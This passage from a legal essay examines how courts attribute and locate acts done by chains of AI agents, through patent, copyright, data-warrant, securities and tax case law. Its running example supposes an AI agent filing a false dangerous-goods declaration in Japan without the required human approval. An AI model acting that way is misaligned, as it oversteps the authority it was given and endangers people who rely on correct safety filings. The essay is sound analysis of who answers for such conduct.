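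Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) writes that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about how the Assistant reaches Amazon, and is correct, it would undermine the fact on which the ruling rests. Constantin also notes that Amazon now relies more on contract law and less on hacking law. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse with a notice that relied on conditions Amazon's customers had accepted.

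### Who makes an automatic copy?

Copyright courts have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1990s. When a machine automatically copies something at a customer's request, a judge has to decide whether the customer or the machine's owner made the copy.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology posted the church's texts to an online discussion group. Netcom, an internet provider, ran computers that automatically stored the messages and passed them on. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed the church's copyright, because direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when somebody else merely uses a company's system to make a copy. But he let the church pursue a claim that Netcom had contributed to the infringement, because the church had warned it about the postings and it might have been able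 to stop them.

Cablevision, an American cable company, wanted to let customers record television programmes on hard drives at its own premises instead of on a box at home. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that a customer who pressed the record button made the copy, even though Cablevision owned the machines and chose the channels. The judges compared the company to a shop that lets the public use its photocopiers. They also distinguished asking a human employee to make a copy, where the employee's act is relevant, from giving a command to a machine that automatically obeys.

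AI agents don't fit that distinction well. They aren't employees, and the Ninth Circuit was probably right that they aren't persons under the CFAA. But an agent that chooses a supplier and writes a document does more than a video recorder obeying a command. A court could fairly ask whether the company that built and configured the agent made some of those choices in advance.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo rented each viewer a tiny antenna in its warehouse and streamed broadcast television from it only when the viewer chose a programme. The Court held, six to three, that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly, mainly because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had amended the Copyright Act to cover. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that Aereo did not perform the programmes because the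 viewers chose them.

One proposal for reconciling these cases is to examine what the operator built its system to do. Netcom's computers carried whatever people posted, while Aereo's equipment existed to deliver broadcasts that Aereo had no licence for. On this view, an operator whose system produces the forbidden result in ordinary use is the actor, even if a user triggers it. This goes further than the majority in *Aereo*, who limited their ruling to services like cable television.

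Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, thinks the Perplexity ruling leaves room for a similar idea. In his view, the ruling invites courts to examine what a provider does to help its users, and the provider becomes the relevant actor once that help passes some undefined line. He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs as a result.

### Does A answer for a filing it never saw?

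In the shipping example, A gave one instruction and B's orchestrator did the rest, including the handover to D. The cases point to different companies as the actor:

| Approach | Likely actor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Centillion* and *CloudofChange* | A | A's instruction set the system going, and A gets the completed paperwork |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | D | The filing reached Japan's system from D's servers, not from A's computer |
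| *Cablevision* | Uncertain | A started the process, but didn't choose the contents of the declaration |
| What the system was built to do | B or D, if its service had no approval step | Unapproved filing would be the normal result |

The *Centillion* reasoning is the least favorable to A. Without A's instruction, nobody would have prepared a declaration for this shipment. B and D may earn fees, but their income is the kind of benefit the court dismissed in *CloudofChange*. A's ignorance of D is no defense, since direct infringement of a patent requires no knowledge. B would not be liable for A's use at the second stage either, because A signed up and sent the instruction voluntarily.

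A could reply that it used B's service and that B then used D's. Qwest's customers completed the system themselves by installing the software on their own computers, but here B's orchestrator added D's agent partway through the task. A patent lists the parts of the system it covers, whereas a safety rule that refers only to "an AI system" may leave a court to decide whether D's agent was part of the system A used.

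The Perplexity ruling does not support treating A as the actor on the theory that an agent is its user's tool, because A's computer never connected to Japan's customs system. If A had instead used an assistant in its own browser to fill in the Japanese form, the ruling would support treating A as the one who entered that system, even if a server elsewhere generated every word.

The approval rule complicates the proposal about what a system was built to do. If B sold a service that filed declarations without ever pausing for a person's approval, B designed it that way and is a natural defendant. If B offered an approval step and A switched it off, A is a natural defendant instead. But if D's agent was supposed to wait for approval and failed to, nobody built a system to file without approval. The proposal then identifies no defendant, although the false declaration is just as dangerous.

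### Putting the duty on the party least able to carry it

The main objection to treating A as the actor is that A could do little to prevent the breach. It couldn't inspect C's model or see D's tools, and it didn't know that a second agent was involved. B could have limited its orchestrator to agents that wait for approval, and D could have refused to file without approval. If A is penalized, the companies that can fix the problem have less reason to do so, and A's main options are to buy a different service or stop using agents for this kind of work.

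A's contract with B may not help it recover the cost. Bristows, a British law firm, warns that customers of agentic AI tools may have very little recourse against suppliers if an agent goes rogue. The Perplexity litigation shows a similar shift of risk towards users. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's conditions on agents apply to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment" of one, not to third parties such as Perplexity, so any breach was by the customers. The judges protected shoppers from one reading of a criminal statute, but Amazon may still be able to pursue them for breach of contract.

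This objection is strongest for the missing approval and weaker for the contents of the declaration. A packed the shipment, or at least knows who did, and is better placed than B or D to know whether the cargo is flammable. If the declaration was false because A described the goods wrongly, it is reasonable to hold A responsible. If A described them correctly and D's agent entered the wrong category, A could have prevented the mistake only if somebody had shown it the declaration before filing it. Making A the actor without giving it a chance to check the filing does little to improve safety.

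Defenders of the rulings can reply that the courts decided narrower questions, such as whether Perplexity "accessed" a computer or NCR "used" a patented system within the meaning of particular statutes. The judges in *Perplexity* left tort and contract open, *Netcom* allowed a claim for contributing to the infringement, and CloudofChange might have fared better if it had kept its inducement claim. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes as ways to allocate responsibility for an agent's acts. Legislatures can also put a duty directly on providers, and some have already barred companies from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

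That reply is correct about the law, but it helps a regulator less than it helps a private claimant. Product liability usually requires that somebody has already suffered harm, and a contract between A and B gives the regulator no rights. An agency enforcing an older statute has to work with that statute's verbs, such as "access", "use" or "file", and if the statute carries criminal penalties, a court may read those verbs narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit did. Without a statute that names providers, the regulator's best route to B might be a rule against contributing to someone else's breach, if it has one. The regulator would then need evidence that B knew its service led to unapproved filings and let them continue. One false declaration probably wouldn't be enough, but a second unapproved filing after a warning from the regulator might be.

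## Locating a system by where it is controlled and where its benefit is obtained

After identifying the company that acted, a regulator must still determine where it acted, because a national rule usually covers only acts in certain places. Patents are limited in the same way, so an American patent gives its owner no rights in Canada. When the parts of a patented system are in several countries, American courts locate its use where the system is controlled and its benefit is obtained. The Federal Circuit first adopted this control-and-beneficial-use test to find the place of use, and *Centillion* later applied it to identify the user.

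### The relay in Canada

The Federal Circuit's *NTP, Inc. v. Research in Motion, Ltd* (2005) concerned the BlackBerry, a handheld device for sending and receiving email over a wireless network. Research in Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, sold it. NTP owned five patents on linking ordinary email systems to wireless networks. An email to an American BlackBerry user took this route:

1. The message reached the user's mail server in the ordinary way.
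2. RIM's software, running on the user's computer or the employer's mail server, copied and encrypted the message and sent it to a component called the Relay, in Canada.
3. The Relay translated the message and passed it to a partner's wireless network.
4. That network delivered it to the handheld.

Four of the five patents described a system or method with an "interface" or "interface switch", and the Relay matched that part in RIM's system. A jury in Virginia found that RIM had infringed, and the trial judge ordered it to pay about $53.7 million. RIM appealed, partly on the ground that American law forbids making, using or selling a patented invention only "within the United States". It argued that the Relay was the control point of the whole system and that, because the Relay was in Canada, the system could not infringe an American patent.

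RIM did not contest the finding that its customers used the system, so the Federal Circuit only had to decide where they used it. The statute requires the *act* to occur within the United States but doesn't specify whether every part of the invention must be there too. RIM relied on *Deepsouth* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that exporting the unassembled parts of a shrimp-cleaning machine did not infringe. The court distinguished that case because the finished machine was entirely abroad, while the BlackBerry system was partly in the United States.

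The judges held that people use a system where they put it into service as a whole, meaning where they control it and benefit from using it. RIM's American customers controlled the transmission of messages and benefited from it, so they used the system in the United States, regardless of where the Relay was.

Much depends on what "control" means here. In an engineering sense, the Relay arguably controlled the system, because no message could reach a handheld without it. The court instead treated the customer as controlling the system by handling the device. That control could be slight, because users could set preferences about which messages to forward, but incoming messages arrived without any command from them. A company that gives an AI agent a standing instruction has at least that much control.

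### Why the method claims failed

RIM won on NTP's method claims that included a step performed at the Relay. The Federal Circuit reasoned that people use the parts of a system collectively, so the use can have one location even if the parts are in several. Using a process, however, means performing each step, so the court held that someone uses a process "within" the United States only if every step takes place there. The step at the Relay took place outside the country, so RIM's customers did not infringe those claims, and RIM could not be liable for inducing infringement.

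The customers, messages and equipment were the same in both parts of the case, and only the form of the claim differed. The fifth patent avoided the problem more simply. Its claims did not mention an interface, so RIM's argument about Canada did not apply to them.

A legislature can face the same difficulty. Suppose a rule forbids planning, preparing and filing a dangerous-goods declaration by AI agent without human approval. If a court read this as a sequence of steps and applied the reasoning from *NTP*, a company could avoid the rule by having its agent do the planning in another country. The court would have only one act to locate if the rule instead forbade either *using* an agent system that files without approval or the filing itself without approval.

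Courts need not apply the every-step rule to a safety statute. Under objective territoriality, a state has jurisdiction if one element of an offence occurs on its territory, so its power to make rules extends much further than the every-step rule. But a defendant would have good reason to cite that rule if the statute lists several steps and doesn't specify its territorial reach.

### A navigation system with a station in Norway

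The control-and-beneficial-use test comes from *Decca Ltd. v. United States*, decided by the United States Court of Claims in 1976. The American government ran a radio navigation system called Omega. A ship or aircraft had to compare signals from three stations at known positions to fix its own position. Two stations were in Hawaii and North Dakota, and the third was in Norway. Decca, a British company, said that Omega infringed its patent. One claim of the patent required three stations.

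The trial judge found it hard to say that the government had *made* this system in the United States, but easier to say that it *used* the system there. The government controlled the Norwegian station's signals from the United States. To synchronise the stations, it had flown an atomic clock from North Dakota to Norway and back. The judge reasoned that navigators use a station wherever they receive its signals and put them to use.

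He wrote that the matter was "not free from doubt" and that his conclusion rested on a combination of circumstances, especially American ownership of the equipment, American control of it and beneficial use in the United States. *NTP* kept the control and beneficial use factors but dropped ownership, which would have counted in RIM's favour.

The judges of the United States Court of Claims adopted his opinion but added reasons of their own that fit *NTP* badly. They located the system in the United States, where its "master" station stood and where the government monitored all the stations. The receivers were scattered and moving at sea, and the judges thought their positions had no necessary connection with the system's location. If a court applied that reasoning to the BlackBerry, the handhelds would not matter and the Relay in Canada would be the obvious candidate for the system's location.

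Lawyers soon accused the Federal Circuit of stretching *Decca*. Homiller (2005), in *From Deepsouth to the Great White North*, criticised the court's first opinion in the case, which it issued in December 2004 and later replaced, but which also relied on control and beneficial use. He argued that *Decca* depended on unusual facts:

- The Omega system could not fit inside one country, whereas RIM could have put its Relay in the United States.
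- The American government was both the operator and the defendant, so there was little danger of a conflict with another state.
- The heart of the invention lay in the parts that were in the United States.

The risk of conflict was real in RIM's case. Homiller notes that the Canadian government took the unusual step of asking the Federal Circuit to rehear it.

In *A Rational Analytical Boundary for Determination of Infringement by Extraterritorially-Distributed Systems*, Osborne (2006) drew a different lesson from the same ruling. The trial judge in *Decca* said the result would have been different if the invention had been a new way of generating signals, because then the Norwegian station would have been beyond the reach of American law. Osborne concluded that courts should locate a system by the part that makes the invention new, and that RIM should have won.

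He also describes *Hughes Aircraft v. United States* (1993), about a British satellite, Ariel 5, that sent X-ray data to NASA. The court found no use in the United States, mainly because the satellite's control point was in England. It reached this result even though NASA received the data for analysis, so receiving a benefit in a country isn't always enough to establish use without control there.

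I find the critics convincing about *Decca*, which was a cautious ruling on odd facts. But Osborne's alternative would be hard to use outside patent law, because a safety rule has no inventive part. The nearest equivalent is probably the component that the rule regulates, such as the approval function, and if a system lacked that function, there would be nothing to locate.

RIM argued in its *Combined Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2005) that the court had invented a new form of infringement and that any extension abroad should be left to Congress. The company Seven Networks (2005) wrote in a brief that nobody had defined "control" or "beneficial use" in the test, so businesses expanding abroad could not know when they were liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

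For the BlackBerry, the uncertainty was manageable in practice because the person holding the device gave the commands and read the messages, and so had both the control and the benefit. The complaint is stronger for AI agents, because the company that gives an instruction may control very little of what the agents then do.

### The punter and the computer in Antigua

Three years before *NTP*, the England and Wales Court of Appeal reached a similar result without a test of control in *Menashe Business Mercantile Ltd. & Anor v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2002). The case concerned a patent on a casino game system with a host computer and a remote terminal. In the system offered by William Hill, a bookmaker, players in Britain received a program, usually on a CD, that turned their computers into terminals for a host computer in Antigua or Curaçao.

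British law forbids supplying someone in the United Kingdom with an essential means of putting an invention "into effect in the United Kingdom". William Hill argued that nobody could put the invention into effect there while the host was abroad. On agreed facts, the judges had to decide only whether the host's location was a defence.

The first judge, Mr Justice Jacob, rejected the defence because the invention had an *effect* in Britain, where the players were. He said any other result would be "monstrous", since a defendant could escape liability by spreading a system across a border. On appeal, William Hill's barrister accepted that his argument meant a system like this one would infringe in no country, but he said a better-drafted patent could have avoided the problem.

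The England and Wales Court of Appeal also rejected the defence, but for a different reason. Lord Justice Aldous pointed out that an effect could be economic, physical or perhaps emotional, and that the statute required someone to put the system to work, which is more than having an effect. He concluded that the punter used the system, and did so in the United Kingdom. The punter used his terminal there, and in substance he used the host there too, although it stood and operated in Antigua, because what mattered to him was what he sent to it and what came back.

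This disagreement matters to a regulator relying on an older statute. If the statute forbids an act, a court may refuse to extend it to everything that has an effect in the country, but may still be willing to locate the act where the user is.

Despite *Menashe*, an English court may still find it relevant that a server is abroad. Mondaq's *Infringement by Overseas Servers Revisited* counted three judgments on the question, two against the company with the server abroad and one in its favour.

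### Comments on a Japanese screen

The Supreme Court of Japan dealt with the problem on March 3, 2025, in two judgments in Dwango's dispute with FC2. FC2, a Nevada corporation, ran video sites for users in Japan. The sites showed viewers' comments while a video played. Dwango held patents on displaying such comments, including one on a system that adjusts them so they don't overlap.

In *Case seeking injunction against patent infringement, etc* (2025), the Supreme Court of Japan had to decide whether FC2 had "produced" a patented system in Japan, although FC2's web server and comment server were in the United States. When a user in Japan opened a page, the web server sent files that made the user's device automatically request the video and the comments, arrange the comments and display the result. At that point the servers and the device together formed the patented system.

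The judges began with the rule that a Japanese patent is effective only in Japan. But they reasoned that information now crosses borders easily, and that the Patent Act could not serve its purpose of encouraging invention if a patent had no force whenever part of the act and part of the system were abroad. They therefore concluded that the patent applies if the act, viewed as a whole, amounts to production "substantially within the territory of Japan".

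They then looked at four things:

1. **The act as a whole.** The system came together automatically when a user in Japan opened a page to receive the service.
2. **The effect.** The adjusted comments appeared on a device in Japan, and that device was itself part of the system.
3. **The server's location.** In relation to that effect, it had "no special meaning" that the servers were abroad.
4. **Economic impact.** Nothing suggested that FC2's conduct had *no* economic impact on the patent holder.

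The last point is a limited finding, because the judges did not require Dwango to prove a loss in Japan. They noted only that nothing suggested an impact was absent.

The other judgment, which has the same English title, concerned a patent on programs and display devices. FC2 argued that it had only sent a program from a server in the United States. The Supreme Court of Japan used the same reasoning to hold that FC2 had acted substantially within Japan, both when it provided the program over a network and when it transferred a program whose only use was to produce the patented device.

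Neither Japanese judgment mentions control. In both, the provider itself produced the system in Japan, although its servers were on another continent. In *NTP* and *Menashe*, the provider's liability instead followed from the customer's use of the system in the country. The Japanese result is more useful to a regulator, who can place a foreign company's act within the country without first having to blame a local user.

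The Supreme Court upheld the Intellectual Property High Court's May 2023 ruling on the system patent. The High Court had considered how FC2 acted, what the part of the system in Japan contributed and where the benefit of the invention could be obtained, among other factors, according to Japan IP Watch's *Follow Up Report Recent IP High Court*. The Supreme Court described an "effect" on a device in Japan and did not adopt the list of factors. Hogan Lovells' *Japan Supreme Court decision closing a loophole for patent infringements* suggests that the list may still be a useful practical guide.

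Japan's legislature may also take up the question. At the time of the judgments, the Japan Patent Office was looking into amending the Patent Act to better protect network inventions, according to Jones Day's *Japanese Supreme Court Building a System That Includes a Server Located Outside* (2025).

### Software sent from America to customers abroad

The Federal Circuit's *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc* (2026) involved the opposite arrangement from *Dwango*, with servers at home and customers abroad. Gen Digital sells Norton antivirus software. It sent the software from servers in the United States to other servers, many of them in foreign countries, and customers downloaded it from one nearby. Columbia University said that a feature of the software infringed its patents. A jury found that the company had made the product in the United States and distributed it from there,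 and awarded the university $185,112,727, of which $94,037,265 was for sales to customers outside the United States.

On March 11, 2026, the judges held that the foreign part of the award could not stand. They followed *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), in which the Supreme Court compared software in the abstract to a blueprint. If someone abroad builds a machine from an American blueprint, the machine is made abroad. Similarly, a copy of Norton that could infringe came into existence only when the customer's computer stored or installed it, which for foreign customers happened outside the United States.

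This ruling fits well with *Dwango*, although it did not use the control-and-beneficial-use test. In *Dwango*, the Japanese judges found that a program sent from the United States to a user in Japan was provided in Japan. The American judges found that a copy installed in Japan was not made in or distributed from the United States. Both courts gave more weight to where the software arrived than to where it came from. A safety regulator in the sending country should be careful about relying on words such as "made" or "distributed" to reach agents that run on customers' machines abroad.

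The ruling on foreign sales will matter only if Columbia's patents survive, because the judges sent the case back for a decision on whether the patents cover something patentable. They also left open an argument that making master copies in the United States was an infringement there that caused the foreign sales. Columbia had not asked for a jury instruction on that theory. If a regulator could show a breach at home, it might make a similar argument for counting foreign harm when it sets the fine.

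Columbia also argued that the company and its foreign customers had jointly infringed one of its method claims. It said the company performed one step in the United States, notifying a group of users about suspicious program behaviour, and the customers performed most of the others. The Federal Circuit repeated the rule from *NTP* that every step must take place in the United States, and held that the rule still applies when infringement is joint.

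*Orthopaedic Hospital v. Encore* (2022) also rests on the principle that attributing a step to a person does not change where the step took place. If an American company directs a contractor in Germany to perform a step, the step may count as the American company's act, but it still took place in Germany.

### Where did the shipping task happen?

In the shipping example, A gave its instruction in France, B's orchestrator ran in Ireland, and D's customs agent filed the false declaration from Singapore with the authorities in Japan. The answer under the control-and-beneficial-use test depends on which meaning of control a court adopts:

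| What counts as control | Place of control | Place of benefit | Where the use took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction, as in *NTP* | France | France | France |
| The servers that coordinate the task, as RIM argued | Ireland | France | Unclear |
| Monitoring and managing the system, as in *Decca* | United States, if B does this from home | France | Unclear |

Under *NTP*, the leading authority, the most likely answer is France, because A started the task and received the completed paperwork there. The location of C's model makes no difference, so nobody has to work out which of the three cloud regions handled a call.

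The other rows show a weakness that the BlackBerry case did not expose. The test considers control and benefit together, and the Federal Circuit has not had to decide what happens when they are in different countries. *Hughes Aircraft* suggests that the place of benefit is not enough on its own. If a court decided that B controlled the system from the United States while A benefited in France, it might find that neither country was the place of use.

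A's instruction is also a weaker form of control than that of a BlackBerry user, who decided what to write and to whom. A did not choose D, had no say in when D filed and may never have seen the declaration. The more an agent decides for itself, the more artificial it is to say that the person who started it controls the whole system.

Japan has the strongest interest in the false declaration, because the mislabelled cargo is on its way there, but the test does not locate the system there. The importer may benefit from receiving the goods, but under *CloudofChange* the benefit that counts is the result the system itself delivers, which here is A's paperwork. Japan suffers only the harm, and the *NTP* opinion quotes an earlier ruling that locates patent infringement where the offending act occurs, "not where the injury is felt".

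The reasoning in *Dwango* would give Japan a better argument. Taken as a whole, the task was meant to put a declaration into a Japanese system and did so, and the location of D's server in Singapore had no special significance for that result. But FC2's user started the process and enjoyed the result in Japan. In the example, the user is in France, and the only thing in Japan is a government computer that accepted a false document. A Japanese court would have to extend the ruling to a case in which nobody in Japan asked for the service.

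A rule written as a list of steps would be even harder to enforce. Suppose it covers taking the instruction, planning the task, preparing the declaration and filing it without approval. Those steps took place across France, Ireland, Singapore and Japan, and part of the planning could have happened in any of three cloud regions, so no single country contains them all. Even if a court attributed D's filing to B, B would have filed from Singapore into Japan, and the steps would be just as scattered.

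The missing approval is also hard to locate, because it never happened. A court could place the omission where B should have built the approval step, where A should have had someone check the filing, or where the unapproved declaration arrived. The patent cases offer little guidance on omissions, because a patent claim lists things that someone did.

Japan could avoid most of this by forbidding anyone to submit an unapproved declaration to its customs system, so that an element of the offence occurs in Japan wherever the agents run. The EU AI Act similarly covers some foreign providers because people use their systems' output in the Union.

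## Locating conduct by its servers or by its customers

Patent courts have mostly refused to let a foreign server decide a case. FC2's American servers made no difference in *Dwango*, and the Canadian Relay mattered in *NTP* only for the method claims. A regulator might still prefer a server-location test to an argument about control or benefit, because an inspector can check where a machine stands. The country that hosts the machine can also send its own officers there without exceeding the territorial limits on enforcement. If every country used the test, each step of a task would fall under only one country's law.

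American courts have had to decide how far to take this idea, first with stored emails and later with trades on a cryptocurrency exchange.

### A mailbox in Dublin

In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for the contents of a Microsoft email account. The 1986 statute protects stored messages and sets out when a provider must disclose them to the government. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. It refused to hand over the emails, which were stored in Dublin, although its staff could have retrieved them from an American office.

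The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sided with Microsoft in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). The judges found that Congress had not clearly meant the warrant provisions to apply abroad. They then considered where the conduct relevant to the provisions' focus would take place. They decided that the focus was the user's privacy, and that a provider invades it where it gains access to the messages, which in this case was Dublin, regardless of where the customer lived or where Microsoft had its headquarters.

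Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but doubted that the place of storage should matter so much for emails in the cloud. The majority answered that even those emails "have a discernible physical location", while the provider, the government and the court may all be unaware of who the user is and where he lives. This is probably the best argument for locating conduct by its servers, and it applies equally to a company that sells an AI agent to anyone with an email address and a credit card.

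The emails were in Dublin because Microsoft's system assigned an account to a data centre according to the country the user gave, and Microsoft did not check the answer. The server's location therefore depended on the customer's own claim, which is a weakness in using it to locate conduct. The magistrate judge who issued the warrant had already noted how easily a criminal could mislead a provider into storing his messages abroad.

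### Files that never stay put

About seven months later, a court in Pennsylvania considered a case involving a network that made the Dublin approach hard to apply. The FBI had warrants for several Google accounts, and both the suspects and the victims were in the United States. Google splits some files into pieces, called shards, and stores the pieces of one file in several countries. Its network also moves data automatically to improve speed and reliability, so a file's location can change between the day agents apply for a warrant and the day they serve it. Google told the court that, for some services, it could not determine where the data was at a given moment.

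Google handed over only the data it could confirm was in the United States. *In re Search of Info. Associated With Accounts*, a ruling in a similar dispute, describes how Google rewrote its search instructions after the Microsoft decision to cover only American data centres. An employee pressed a key to run the search, and Google produced whatever came back. The files investigators received therefore depended on where the network happened to have stored them.

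Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter ordered Google to produce the rest of the data in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (2017). He reasoned that copying data from a foreign server to California is not a seizure, since Google regularly moves data between centres without telling its customers. The search would take place when FBI agents read the copies in Pennsylvania. He was also concerned about relying on the usual way to get evidence from abroad, which is to ask the other country for help under a treaty. The government had pointed out that here "no one knows which country to ask".

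In August 2017, Judge Juan Sánchez of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania upheld the order in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*. He held that the relevant places are where the provider is located and where it discloses the data. By then, every other magistrate judge and district court to consider the Microsoft analysis had rejected it.

Congress settled the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which added a provision to Title 18 of the U.S. Code requiring providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant for the Dublin emails. The Supreme Court had agreed to review the 2016 Microsoft ruling, but the new warrant left nothing to decide, so the justices vacated the ruling in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

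The EU has made a similar choice in its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). In criminal cases, an authority in one member state can order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the data is stored. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* gives the deadline as ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and the maximum penalty as 2% of worldwide turnover. Storage location still matters a little, because a provider may object that the order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country where the data may be.

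These statutes are good evidence that lawmakers found server location unworkable for collecting records, but they don't determine where a violation took place. "Control" also requires less here than in *NTP*, because the power to retrieve a record is enough. In the shipping example, Company B could control every log on its own servers without having had any influence over what D's agent wrote in the declaration.

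### An exchange that claimed no home

In a securities case, a court again relied on the location of servers, as a fallback. Since the Supreme Court's *Morrison* decision in 2010, the main American securities statute has covered securities listed on American exchanges and "domestic transactions" in other securities. A transaction is domestic if the parties became irrevocably bound to it in the United States, or if title passed there.

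Investors in several American states had bought crypto-tokens on Binance, an online exchange that matches buyers with sellers. They alleged that the tokens were unregistered securities. Binance had started in China and moved its nominal headquarters to Japan and then to Malta. When Malta's regulators denied that Binance was a Maltese company, its chief executive said it had always operated in a decentralised way.

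A district court dismissed the investors' case against Binance in 2022. Law360's *Binance Ruling Spotlights Muddled Post-Morrison Landscape* (2024) recounts that the investors had argued that title passed over servers in California that hosted Binance's website, and that the judge found this insufficient. Binance rented the servers from Amazon, and FBT Gibbons' *Binance Decision Clarifies Extraterritorial Application of U.S. Securities Laws* reports that the judge gave little weight to server locations chosen by a third party.

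The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Williams v. Binance* (2024). Both sides agreed that buyers and sellers became bound when Binance matched their orders. Binance said the matching happened on an exchange outside the United States. The court said the place of matching "cannot be 'nowhere'" and located it on the servers Binance rented, which the investors said were mostly or entirely in California.

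They also had a reason that did not depend on servers. The investors had placed their orders and sent their payments from home, and Binance's terms did not let them withdraw an order on their own. So the investors had plausibly committed themselves while in the United States.

The judges limited the first reason. Binance had not registered in any country, and no other state seemed to consider itself responsible for the exchange. They wrote that the result might have been different if everyone had understood that they were trading on a foreign-registered exchange and a server in the United States had processed the trade by "happenstance". In a footnote, they accepted that the laws of several countries could apply to a transaction like this, especially if someone had tried to keep it outside every country's law.

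The investors only had to make plausible allegations, so the ruling doesn't establish where Binance matched any trade. The Supreme Court declined to review it in January 2025 (The Block, *Judge blocks Binance from pushing class action suits over token sales*). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration (White & Case, *Federal court denies arbitration in putative class action against crypto platform*). A federal court in Texas took guidance from the earlier ruling's reasoning but still found no domestic transaction on another exchange (Mondaq, *Western District of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cryptocurrency Exchange*).

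### When software picks the server

Cloud providers' automatic routing between regions creates a version of Google's problem for AI agents, though a milder one because logs can often show afterwards where a request went. The bigger difficulty is that the location may mean very little. If a model ran in Ohio for two seconds because Ohio had spare capacity, knowing this doesn't help identify who could have prevented a breach or who suffered from it.

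A company using such a service also can't know in advance which country's safety rule it has to follow. It could remove the doubt by keeping its processing in one country, but then it would be choosing its own regulator. If server location alone decided which rules applied, a country with strict rules would give companies a reason to run their agents elsewhere, and its residents could still be exposed to what those agents did.

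Server location is still a sensible basis for rules about the servers themselves, such as physical security or log retention, because the person who must comply runs the server and can be expected to know where it is.

### How tax authorities find the customer

Tax law already locates many sales of digital services by the customer. Before 2015, an EU company that sold apps, music or e-books to consumers in other member states charged them its own country's value added tax (VAT), a consumption tax that businesses collect from their customers. Several big sellers, including Amazon and Apple's iTunes, ran such sales from Luxembourg, which had the lowest standard rate in the EU. Since January 2015, suppliers have generally had to charge the rate of the consumer's country, with an exception for EU businesses that sell very little across borders.

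The supplier has to work out where that is. The EU's VAT Implementing Regulation contains presumptions for some cases. If the customer buys through a mobile network, for instance, the supplier looks at the country code on the SIM card. For most other online sales, the supplier needs two pieces of evidence that don't contradict each other, which can include:

- the customer's billing address;
- the IP address of the customer's device, or another method of geolocation;
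- bank details, such as the country of the account that paid;
- other commercially relevant information.

Suppose a woman who lives in Lyon subscribes to an AI writing tool during a trip to Brussels. Her IP address is Belgian, but her billing address and bank account are French. Because two pieces of evidence point to France, the supplier charges French VAT, even if it is American and its servers are in Ireland. The supplier doesn't need an office in France, because it can register in one member state and file a single return there, and that state passes the tax on to the others.

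EU suppliers with no more than €100,000 of such sales a year can rely on one piece of evidence of a customer's location if it comes from someone else involved in the sale, such as a payment company. The EU added this concession because collecting two pieces was a burden for small businesses.

California uses a benefit test when it taxes corporations that operate in several states. In general, the state taxes a share of a company's profit equal to the share of its sales that belong to California. A sale of services belongs there to the extent that the purchaser received the benefit of the service there. For an individual customer, the seller normally starts with the billing address. For a business customer, the regulation California adopted in 2012 set out a series of steps, and the seller used the first one that gave an answer:

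1. the contract, or the seller's own books and records;
2. a reasonable approximation;
3. the place from which the customer placed the order;
4. the customer's billing address.

California has since added special rules for some kinds of sale, but the basic method is easy to illustrate. A software company sells a payroll service for $1 million to a retailer with 400 employees, 100 of whom work in California. The retailer's billing address is in Texas. The contract doesn't mention locations, but the seller's records show where each employee works, so step 1 gives an answer:

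$1,000,000 × 100 ÷ 400 = $250,000 assigned to California

If the seller has $10 million in total sales and no other sales in California, 2.5% of its profit is taxable there, or $50,000 on a profit of $2 million. Going by the billing address would have assigned the whole sale to Texas, which is presumably why the regulation put that method last for business customers.

### Where customer evidence goes wrong

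Customers can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country and costs very little. Binance officially shut out American users in September 2019, but the investors alleged that it told them how to get around the block with a VPN. An IP address is nearly worthless as evidence of location when the customer and the supplier both prefer a false one. Bank details are harder to fake, which is one advantage of requiring two different kinds of evidence.

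The EU's rules protect a supplier who relied on its evidence honestly, because a tax office can overturn the presumed location only if there are signs of misuse or abuse by the supplier. This protection is reasonable when a mistake sends a few euros to the wrong treasury, but more doubtful when a mistake means that nobody checked a shipment of dangerous goods.

Business customers with several sites cause a different problem. Under the VAT rules, the supplier has to identify which establishment is using the service from the nature of the service, the contract, the VAT number and who pays. If that fails, it can use the customer's main place of business. California instead splits the sale in proportion to use. Safety rules can't be split this way, because a requirement such as human approval can't be met in part. If a customer's staff use one agent from four countries, either all four countries'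 rules apply to the same task, or a legislator has to choose one site somewhat arbitrarily.

Tax rules also have an advantage that safety rules often lack, because every sale has a buyer whose payment leaves a record. A person harmed by an unsafe act may have bought nothing from anyone involved.

### Servers and customers in the shipping example

Both kinds of evidence are available for the false declaration, and they point to five named countries, along with whichever regions ran C's model:

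| Evidence | Points to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| B's orchestrator server | Ireland | B can move it |
| Servers running C's model | Any of three regions | Software chooses the region for each call |
| D's server | Singapore | D can move it |
| Customs computer that accepted the declaration | Japan | Relevant only if the rule concerns filing |
| A's billing address, IP address and bank | France | No connection with the cargo's destination |
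| B's billing address, as D's customer | United States | B didn't receive the goods or file the form |

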